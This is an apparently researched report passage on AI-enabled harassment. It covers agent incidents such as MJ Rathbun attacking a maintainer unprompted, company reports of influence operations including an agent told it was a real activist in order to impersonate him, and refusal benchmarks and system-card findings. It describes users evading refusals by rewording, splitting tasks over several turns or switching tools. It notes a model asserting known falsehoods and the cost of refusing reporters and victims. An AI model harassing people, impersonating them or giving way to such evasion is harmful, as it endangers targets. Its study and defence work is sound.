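This is weak evidence of an unprompted attack. Bryan Jacobs confirmed that he operated the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. An editor also found that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string, so someone was paying attention. The complaint was mild, and part of it concerned things the editor may have done. The case still shows how an agent could use a platform's complaints procedure against a person.

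A dispute in November 2026 better illustrates how persistently an agent can complain. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, lost access to his Facebook pages on 7 November. Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026) reports that complaints had reached three federal agencies by 9 November, and that three lawmakers and the White House had heard about the dispute within ten days of the lockout. On 16 November, Thomas sued Facebook's owner, Meta, for $75,000. He said his agent had written the lawsuit and handled the whole case.

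Court papers and a form Thomas signed for a senator's office confirm much of this, but the evidence for how much of the work the agent did is mainly his own account. The headline calls the agent "rogue", although he had let it handle the case. The target was a large company, and his grievance may well have been justified. The same number of complaints about a private person, sent to an employer, a licensing board and the police, could do serious harm even if each body eventually dismissed them.

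A comment on The Shamblog is the report closest to a directed campaign, but also the hardest to check. Someone using the name Miss Kitty wrote that she had deleted a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her. She did not name the platform or give evidence that the bots used language models, and simple scripts can also send insults.

| Case | Evidence that an agent did it | Evidence that nobody ordered it | Was a person attacked? |
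|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Strong | Moderate, mostly the operator's word | Yes |
| TomWikiAssist | Strong | Weak | Mildly, through a complaint and blog posts |
| Joe Thomas's agent | Moderate | None, since he let it run the case | No, the target was a company |
| Miss Kitty's 300 bots | Weak | None, since she blames a stalker | Yes, if her account is true |

Some unwanted contact from agents has not been hostile. In December 2025, agents from AI Village, a public experiment, sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited "acts of kindness". Willison thought these wasted the developers' time, but that the attack on Shambaugh was significantly worse.

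### What a single case can show

The matplotlib incident is good evidence that an agent with ordinary tools can research a named person, write accusations and publish them within hours. It is weaker evidence that an agent will do this without being told to, because that claim depends on the operator's account.

Estimating how often either happens requires a count of attacks and a count of agents that had the opportunity. Manita and Amari cite a security company's count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Dividing the one known attack by 41,000 would not give a reliable rate, because many other installations were probably not exposed, many agents never deal with strangers, and some attacks may have gone unreported.

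Existing lists of incidents do not solve this problem. METR, which evaluates AI models, based *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly on what AI developers have disclosed about their own systems. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. A developer's report would be unlikely to include someone harassed by a stranger's agent.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, a broader study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that credible reports of AI "scheming" grew 4.9-fold over its collection period, while negative discussion of AI in general grew only 1.3-fold. Growing public attention is therefore less likely to explain the whole increase. But scheming is a much wider category than harassment, and the number of agents in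 use may also have grown. The same article describes MJ Rathbun as shaming "its human controller", although Shambaugh had no control over it. A researcher who relied on that description would not count the incident as an attack on an outsider.

Matias's November 2026 request for examples linked only to Shambaugh's article, then nine months old. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both disclosed that they were agents, which made their cases easier to recognise. An agent that posed as a person would probably be missing from any collection of cases, because its target might never suspect software was involved.

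## What AI companies and platforms have found and removed

AI companies and platforms have records of their users' activity that outside researchers cannot see. They sometimes publish reports on users they have banned, and a few of these reports describe a harassment campaign from the attacker's side.

### A user linked to Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed example. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against foreign opponents and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's investigators then searched the internet for activity that matched the reports.

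According to one status report, 300 operators in the user's province worked on these campaigns, and according to others, there were similar teams elsewhere in China. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, with tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms and millions on Chinese ones. Over time, the user referred to more than 100 tactics, including some meant to discredit critics or pressure them psychologically and others that exploited platforms' rules.

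All these numbers come from one person. CyberScoop pointed out that evidence exists of only one ChatGPT account used by the agency. Someone who writes progress reports also has a reason to exaggerate the work's scale and success.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, emailed complaints to politicians under the guise of foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right leanings. It also covered the cost of living, American tariffs and positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

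ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, but the operation apparently went ahead anyway. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that followed most of the plan but left out the part about Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI could check this because the status report included a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". From late October, a few posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv paired it with memes about Takaichi. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a more natural Japanese version of the phrase. One YouTube channel used both versions, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording. None of this material seems to have come from OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

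Few people saw the posts OpenAI found. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, most of the posts on X had no likes or replies, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

ChatGPT's refusal to help did not stop the operators. Nobody knows whether the campaign would have been better, or started sooner, with its help. The user's return to ChatGPT was the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If OpenAI had closed the account right after the refusal, it might have counted the case as a success.

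### Which claims OpenAI could match

OpenAI looked for public traces of the user's other claims. The table separates what it found from what remained uncertain.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found | What remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A website exposed personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site whose logo used the same unusual name, which OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024 | What effect it had on the dissidents |
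| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 news report about such posts, and an X account posing as his funeral committee | Who ran the X account |
| Thousands of complaints led X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo | The account was restricted, and lookalike accounts appeared in searches | Whether anyone sent the complaints and whether they caused the restriction |
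| Fake accounts posed as dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on the same day | Who created them |
| More than 50 fake accounts attacked a pro-Taiwan user on X, who also received terrorist images in private messages | No match | The whole claim |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No match | The whole claim |

The complaints against Hui Bo are an example of abusive reporting, or false reports to a platform. According to the user, operators provoked Hui into arguing back by posting abusive replies to him, then reported his answers. A moderator who saw only a reported answer might find that it did break the rules. The restriction on his account is consistent with the user's description, but X could have had another reason.

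A matching post shows that somebody used a tactic, but not necessarily the user's colleagues. The user could have read about the fake obituary in the news and taken credit for it. The Takaichi hashtag is stronger evidence because few people were using it when it appeared in the status report.

The hashtag also led OpenAI to an X account that had attacked other people. The account posted five messages with the hashtag in November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a single post by Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". The replies insulted Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and accused them of being foreign spies. A moderator who looked at the account between January and November would have seen only those nine replies. The accounts that abused Maria Ressa on Twitter were similarly hard to judge one at a time.

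Some of the tactics also appear in a 2023 case in which the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing critics through fake accounts, hacking into their livestreams and doxxing a dissident. Those accusations did not depend on the ChatGPT user's reports.

### Few readers, but some silent dissidents

In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

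The true audience may have been even smaller, because some of the shares and comments could have come from the operation's own accounts. But the threshold of 300 is high enough that a post with 200 genuine shares would count as a failure, even though it could seriously harm someone who is not famous. The figure is still more believable than most of the user's claims, because an official who wanted to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent such a poor result.

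Another case in OpenAI's February report suggests why so few posts spread. A user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. This fits the argument that a post's reach depends more on who posts it than on how easily someone can write it.

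But shares and comments do not measure the attacks' effect on their targets. The user's reports described dissidents who lost followers, became less active or gave up because of the harassment. OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly.

It could not confirm the claims, however, and three of the named targets, Li Ying, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user, still had active accounts on 30 November 2025. These three may be unusually persistent. Checking the claims would require the names of the people who had supposedly stopped posting and a record of how often they posted before and after the attacks.

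Even that record might not show that online abuse was the cause. The user also described officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. Another report said officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. Tactics like these could make someone stop posting even if they had never read an abusive reply.

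### How much of the work AI did

The status reports describe work by hundreds of people, with some help from AI. The teams apparently used models to monitor and profile targets, translate, produce content and write internal documents. They seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models run on their own machines. One monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models, but OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them.

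ChatGPT was used mostly for clerical work. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent chose targets or ran a campaign by itself. The fake obituary dates from August 2023, when AI agents were far less capable, and writing it did not require one.

In 2025, Chinese police had access to good open-weight models and apparently still used hundreds of operators. This is some evidence that well-funded attackers did not replace their staff as soon as capable models became available. The models may not have been reliable enough, or the police may have had little reason to cut their own staff. Some of the work, such as putting up posters, also had to be done in person. Models have improved a great deal since, so these teams may now divide the work between people and models differently.

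### OpenAI's reports from June and October

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) also describes harassment of Chinese dissidents. One of the two groups of ChatGPT accounts it covers probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The team asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying and for short comments insulting him. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. The team also tried to harass at least three other commentators.

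The second group produced large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of which harassed dissidents. OpenAI does not describe a refusal in that case. Refusal may have depended on the wording of the request or how personal the insult was, but it is impossible to tell without the prompts.

The first group came closer to automating its work. It asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions across several platforms. It also used ChatGPT to edit a report about Facebook that discussed how to build believable everyday personas, keep backup accounts and hide the connections between accounts from the platform. Generating text does not by itself make these tasks easier. The requests still suggest a team of people using software, and OpenAI does not say whether the code worked.

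Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two groups received little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an influence operation spreads. The scale is meant for attempts to influence the public, so a campaign of threats seen only by its target would also be in the lowest category.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and an Iranian operation that invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's false stories travelled so far that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.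 The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their batches of social media comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Like the Chinese police user, the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

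Although neither operation was mainly a harassment campaign, their most successful material reached people through news outlets or a seemingly independent organisation. Someone who wanted to ruin a person's reputation with a forged document could try the same thing. Getting the material out this way required people, including researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

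### Where agents do appear

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the clearest company record of an agent used against specific people. It describes an influence operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group. Its members shared an agent platform called Viktor, which ran on Claude.

The operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now that person. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

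The platform's memory files held instructions and lists of approved sources, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. A committee still approved material, and staff passed it to managers for review.

The operation aimed to persuade and recruit people, so it was not a harassment campaign in the usual sense, but it used several abilities that such a campaign would need, including research on individuals, long-term memory and convincing replies in real time. An agent that can impersonate someone to their own contacts could also damage that person's reputation by sending those contacts offensive messages or false confessions.

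Anthropic also banned an account whose single user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot". A file of standing instructions, used in hundreds of sessions, gave the persona the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The user compiled dossiers on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The user also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent human rights experts who had criticised the United Arab Emirates' (UAE) conduct in Sudan. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence but could not confirm that the dossiers had reached anyone.

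One user in the UAE operation did research and writing that might otherwise have required a small team. Comparing this user with the 300 Chinese operators is not a fair measure of the labour saved, because the UAE operation also had a paid network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and Anthropic could see only the user's work with Claude.

In the strongest example of one person replacing a team, someone in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran a program that used Claude to write false political news in fixed batches. It generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 longer stories, some of which accused opponents of the Awami League of being foreign agents. The program needed very little human oversight after set-up. It was simpler than an agent because it followed a fixed sequence and did not decide what to do next, but a person who wants to repeat accusations every day may not need anything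 more advanced.

In an earlier report, Anthropic described an "influence-as-a-service" business. Anthropic considered it especially novel that the operators used Claude to make decisions as well as to produce content.

### What happened after refusals

Models refused requests in several of these cases, with different results. In Malaysia, a commercial platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some of the work. Anthropic reports that the customer then negotiated milder wording and continued to build the system.

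In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. This refusal may have done more good than the one in the Takaichi case. The propaganda continued, but Claude's text did not give security forces a list of people to pursue.

These examples cannot show how often models refuse, because companies are more likely to publish a refusal than a harmful answer that nobody noticed. After a refusal, a determined user may reword the request or use another tool, as the examples show.

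### What platforms can see

The platforms used in the Chinese operation could settle several questions about it. X would have records of how many complaints it received about Hui Bo, which accounts sent them and whether they led to the restriction. Bluesky could check whether the five accounts resembling his shared a device or an internet connection. OpenAI had to rely on creation dates and search results instead.

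Platforms sometimes publish this kind of investigation. In August 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, more than two years before OpenAI's investigators connected the ChatGPT user's reports to the same network. Meta had earlier removed V_V, the anti-vaccine movement, for coordinated harassment, even though many of the accounts belonged to real people. Before OpenAI published its June report, X appears to have suspended a group of accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT, and it did so independently of OpenAI's assessment.

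Large platforms also publish totals for the bullying and harassment they remove, but these are less useful for judging sustained attacks on one person. A million removed posts could mean a million people who each received one insult, or a few thousand who received hundreds each. The total can also rise because abuse increased, detection improved or the platform changed its rules. It doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the posts.

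Abusive reporting makes such totals even harder to interpret. If attackers use false reports to get a target's post removed, the platform may count the removal as successful enforcement and the victim as an offender. Successful appeals would correct some of these errors, but only for people who know they can appeal and still have the energy to do so.

Platform records would be more useful if platforms counted targets as well as posts. The records could show how many people received abuse from many connected accounts, how long each attack lasted, and how many complaints against the targets turned out to be false. Platforms could publish these figures without naming anyone.

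### Who is missing from the records

AI companies do not publish every case they find. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. The report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Harassment of private individuals is not one of them, so attacks on people appear mainly when they are part of a larger operation.

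OpenAI's choice of what to report also favours organised political campaigns. Its June report focuses on criticism of American data centres and technology policy, and on false claims about OpenAI, with only a few paragraphs on the harassment of dissidents. Its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. These are reasonable subjects for a company that wants to expose foreign governments, but they reveal little about harassment by stalkers or former partners.

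State operations are also easier to recognise and investigate. The people running them reuse slogans across many accounts and write reports for their superiors, and their campaigns attract outside researchers. A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. A man who asks a chatbot for ten cruel messages and sends them to his former wife leaves no hashtag to search for. The company might ban him without disclosing it publicly, partly to protect her privacy.

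Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic discovered a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own service. If a user moves to an open-weight model, there may be no provider to notice the activity.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. In the Bangladesh case, one person used all 29 of the banned Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind the operation to try to open more.

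These records don't rule out harassment by agents. When Anthropic investigated a data theft from about 200 organisations, it found that AI agents had done nearly all of the work. Since Anthropic can recognise agents when it investigates them, the lack of a similar harassment case is weak evidence that large, organised attackers had not handed whole campaigns to Claude by August 2026. It provides almost no evidence about private attackers or unprompted attacks. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, said they had deliberately split the agent's work between providers.

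## Whether models refuse to take part

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but one refusal does not show how often models refuse such requests. Researchers measure this by giving many models the same harmful tasks and counting the refusals. Few of these tests have separate results for harassment, and most use prompts that state the harmful purpose, which a real attacker could leave out.

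### Rules, training and classifiers

A provider sets rules for users, then trains the model to decline requests that break them. In 2024, Anthropic's usage policy told users not to "coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group", as Andriushchenko and colleagues noted. It also banned deceptive or misleading information about a person. Training makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it, and the same model may refuse a request in one setting and carry it out in another.

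Providers can also run classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful requests or answers and can block them. OpenAI uses both trained refusals and classifiers, and later investigates suspicious activity. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained that model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

A classifier that checks one message at a time could catch a death threat, but not the fiftieth polite message to someone who has asked the sender to stop. A provider has to connect separate conversations to catch that. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard does this, but the tests OpenAI describes concern self-harm and violence.

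### AgentHarm in 2024

AgentHarm is the best-known test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each of its eleven categories. They made four versions of each task, varying the amount of detail and whether the agent got a hint about which tool to use first. The tools are simulated, so no message reaches anyone.

In one harassment task, the agent gets a fictional man's name, email address and home address, along with instructions to stalk him. It has to send him threats, reply to his posts and publish his details so that strangers will threaten him too. In a harmless version of the task, the agent uses the same six tools to thank him and praise his work.

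The test uses a language model to judge whether the agent refused, and a separate checklist for each task to measure how much the agent completed, for example by checking whether it used the right tools in the right order. An agent can get a low completion score because it refused or because it tried and failed.

| Model (2024) | Tasks refused | Average score | Average score when it did not refuse |
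|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well on the few tasks it accepted, so its low average score came almost entirely from refusals. Llama's low score was partly due to poor performance on the tasks.

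These figures cover all eleven categories, from copyright to terrorism, so they are not harassment rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that results varied by category but reported category scores for only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each category has ten original tasks, so one or two unusual tasks could noticeably change a harassment score.

Some agents obeyed only in part. GPT-4o sometimes made the first tool call and then wrote a respectful message instead of the derogatory one it had been told to send. The target of a real campaign would benefit from this as much as from a refusal.

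### Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent

In AgentHarm, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less often when a request needed tools. GPT-4o refused 73% of requests that needed only a written answer and 50% of similar requests that needed tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% and 89%.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found a much larger gap in some newer and smaller models. They gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools and an instruction to use them. The refusal rate fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Gemma 4 12B's rate fell from 93.5% to 78.0%, and Qwen3 32B's from 96.8% to 29.5%.

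Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell once the tools were available, even when the researchers told the model to answer in words.

The researchers also found that the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as clearly with tools as without. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. This suggests that these models still detect the harm but fail to act on it. Developers who test refusals only in chat will probably overestimate how safe their agents are.

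The test set-up can affect refusal rates more than the choice of model does. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9% of AgentHarm's tasks, while Rodríguez and colleagues found that it refused 9.6% with tools. The two teams used different instructions and scoring, and the first team's Llama models often had trouble producing valid tool calls. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers ran the model.

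### Harassment on imitation websites

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade et al., 2025) tested agents on working copies of four kinds of website, including a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service. It included 250 harmful tasks, 50 of them harassment, each paired with a similar harmless one. One harassment task requires the agent to tell a customer that her order will be cancelled unless she sends money to a personal account.

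Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 31%, and Qwen2-VL 72B less than 1%. The models' completion rates differed by less than 15 percentage points in the harassment category, a smaller spread than for illegal activity.

GPT-4o completed 23% of the harmful tasks, and lack of ability partly explains why it didn't complete more. It completed only 34% of the harmless tasks, so it would have failed at many of the harmful ones even if it had never refused. Agents have become far more capable since early 2025, so a newer model with the same refusal rate would probably do more damage.

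Tur and colleagues also recorded when models refused. On the tasks they wrote by hand, Claude refused 19% immediately and another 45% after starting. If the task is to post one abusive comment, a late refusal may still prevent all of the harm. But an agent that has to contact a target's employer, relatives and friends could have sent some of the messages before it stops.

### Tasks spread over several turns

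A user can also split a task across several messages. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving the agent the whole AgentHarm task in one message.

| Model | Score from one message | Score over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

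Every model completed more of the harmful work over several turns. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the second column gives the best result from up to ten attempts. But a persistent attacker can also try ten times, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

The first column shows little consistent progress since 2024. GPT-5.1 scored half as high as GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different tasks and a more capable model scores higher on the tasks it does not refuse. Like the 2024 results, these figures combine all the categories.

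### Tests devoted to harassment

In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model play a harasser and another play the victim for up to ten turns. Given only a role and a goal, Llama 3.1 8B refused 11% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 25% of the time. The researchers scored the harassment as successful 64% of the time for Llama and 39% for Gemini.

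Insults were the most common kind of abuse. Llama produced them 51% of the time, racial or cultural abuse 9% of the time and sexual harassment less than 1% of the time. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse because these carry the greatest legal and reputational risk, and have done less about ordinary cruelty.

The paper's own results support this explanation for racial abuse but not for sexual harassment. Retraining Llama on harassing conversations removed nearly all refusals. Racial and cultural abuse then rose to 41%, while sexual harassment stayed at about 1%. The original model may have produced little sexual harassment because the scenarios rarely called for it.

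The study used small or older models, and both sides of each conversation were software. A model might be more willing to insult a character in a simulation than a real person whose profile it has just read. Still, if safeguards are weakest against ordinary insults, that would help someone who wants to exhaust a target with hundreds of messages that contain no threats or slurs.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) covers sustained pressure, repeated contact and switching communication channels. The user was the attacker in 20 scenarios and the victim in another 20. Agents complied harmfully in six of the attacker scenarios and none of the victim scenarios. An additional check designed for relationships reduced the six to zero, but refusals also increased.

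This is encouraging, but 20 scenarios is a small sample. If an agent harmed one victim in seven, a test of this size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. Finding no harmful answers also doesn't show that the victims got the help they asked for, because a refusal would not count as harmful compliance.

### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. System cards cover newer models than the academic studies do, but they often combine many kinds of harm in one figure. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that broke Anthropic's rules, a figure that covers all the policy areas it tested.

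Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did. The card has separate sections on subjects including child safety, eating disorders and election integrity, but none on harassment.

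Anthropic also tested whether agents could run influence campaigns by themselves. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models. Still, the result suggests that refusal, rather than a lack of ability, increasingly stops models from doing such work.

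OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding harmful actions when working as an agent. OpenAI tested the model's actions as well as its final answer, which matters because an agent could publish someone's home address and then refuse to continue. The examples in OpenAI's summary are planning violent attacks and committing fraud, which don't show how the model would treat a request to investigate a neighbour.

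OpenAI built these tests from difficult real conversations and ran them without its classifiers, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users get harmful help. Most academic tests do not measure this either, because they use deliberately harmful tasks. An attacker using a commercial product may face more obstacles than there were in the tests.

### The same request with two purposes

The stalking task in AgentHarm is easy to recognise because the user calls it stalking. Tur and colleagues acknowledge that *SafeArena* also tests only explicit harmful intent. Their example of a harder case is a request to delete every post by a particular forum user. This could be an attack or a moderator's response to harassment, and the agent would have to read the posts to find out.

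Much of the work in a reputational attack is just as ambiguous. Suppose a reporter asks an agent to profile a candidate for mayor. The agent looks up her past employers, business partners, court records and old posts, and checks whether an anonymous account belongs to her. A stalker might ask for the same information about a former girlfriend who has moved to another city. Most of the searches would be identical, and each is usually lawful.

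The target provides a clue, since a candidate for mayor has a public role and the former girlfriend may not. But reporters also investigate private people, such as a landlord or a witness, and stalkers also target politicians. The details requested may be a better clue. A reporter writing a profile rarely needs to know when someone leaves the gym or to get an alert whenever she posts a photograph. A request for a home address is harder to judge, because a reporter may need it to check whether a candidate lives in the city or to send her a letter asking for comment.

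An agent could ask why a user wants information about someone, but a stalker can claim to be a reporter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. A stricter model would cause problems for freelance reporters, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

Complaints raise a different problem, because an agent may be unable to tell a true one from an invented one. A patient might ask an agent to write to a licensing board about a nurse who gave him the wrong drug, and the nurse's former husband might make the same request about an incident he invented. The two letters could be identical, and the agent has no access to the hospital's records. Refusing both requests would protect careless nurses as well as innocent ones.

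The difference may appear only later, when the former husband asks for nine more letters signed with other patients' names and sends them to the hospital, the board and the police. The false names are better evidence of an attack than the number of letters, since a real patient might also write to all three. The agent or its provider would need a record of the earlier requests to notice the pattern. If the husband starts a new conversation for each letter and the provider does not link the conversations, each letter may look like a first complaint.

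A model has a better chance of noticing false claims when it writes a critical article, because it can check the accusations against its sources. It can report that a maintainer closed a request and leave out the claim that he did so from insecurity. But to do this, it must resist pressure to make unfounded claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false more often than recent Claude models did, when it judged the harm to be low. A small lie about a person may look harmless in one article but still do damage when repeated across many.

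Even perfect fact-checking would not prevent every attack. True but private information can put someone in danger, and a true story about a mistake someone made 20 years ago can become harassment if it is sent to every new employer that person has.

### Who loses when models refuse too much

Because legitimate and harmful requests look alike, a model that refuses more stalkers will usually refuse more reporters too. If 10 of every 1,000 requests to research a named person came from stalkers, a model that refused 90% of those and 5% of the rest would turn away 9 stalkers and about 50 people with legitimate reasons. If it refused only 0.5% of the legitimate requests, it would turn away about 5 people with legitimate reasons.

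These numbers are invented, and wrongly helping can do more harm than wrongly refusing. A reporter who gets a refusal can usually do the research another way, while a woman whose stalker finds her address may have to move. This is a reason to accept some unnecessary refusals when someone asks for a private person's location, but a weaker reason to refuse a request for a politician's voting record.

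Victims may lose the most from mistaken refusals. In the UN Women survey, about a quarter of the women who went to the police said officers were reluctant or refused to investigate, so many victims may have to collect evidence themselves. A woman might ask an agent to save every message from a man who threatens her, look for his other accounts and check them each day for new posts. Out of context, this looks like surveillance of a named person. The material is also full of threats and slurs, which could trigger a classifier even though she did not write them.

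Whistleblowing can look like a reputational attack. A nurse who reports a surgeon has to name him, make a serious accusation and perhaps repeat it to other bodies if the first one ignores her. She may also want to remain anonymous, as an attacker would.

Developers report that unnecessary refusals are rare. Mythos 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, so making a model safer does not have to make it refuse more harmless requests. These summaries do not cover how the models treated reporters, whistleblowers or victims.

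AgentHarm does not settle the question either. Models almost never refused its harmless tasks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote those tasks to avoid refusals. A request to thank a man for his work is much easier to approve than a request to collect evidence that he threatened someone. A better test would pair a stalker's request with a victim's request for nearly the same searches, and measure how often the model helped each.

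A model can also give partial help. It could summarise a person's public career but leave out her home address, draft a complaint but refuse to sign it with someone else's name, or write an article but wait for a person to approve it before publication. Claude did something similar in the Central African Republic case. Partial help would inconvenience a reporter less than a refusal, but an attacker might still find it useful.

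### Attacks that nobody requested

Most of these tests begin with a person asking for something harmful. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody made such a request, although the agent's personality file was combative. To prevent the attack, the model would have had to reject its own plan after Scott Shambaugh closed its code submission.

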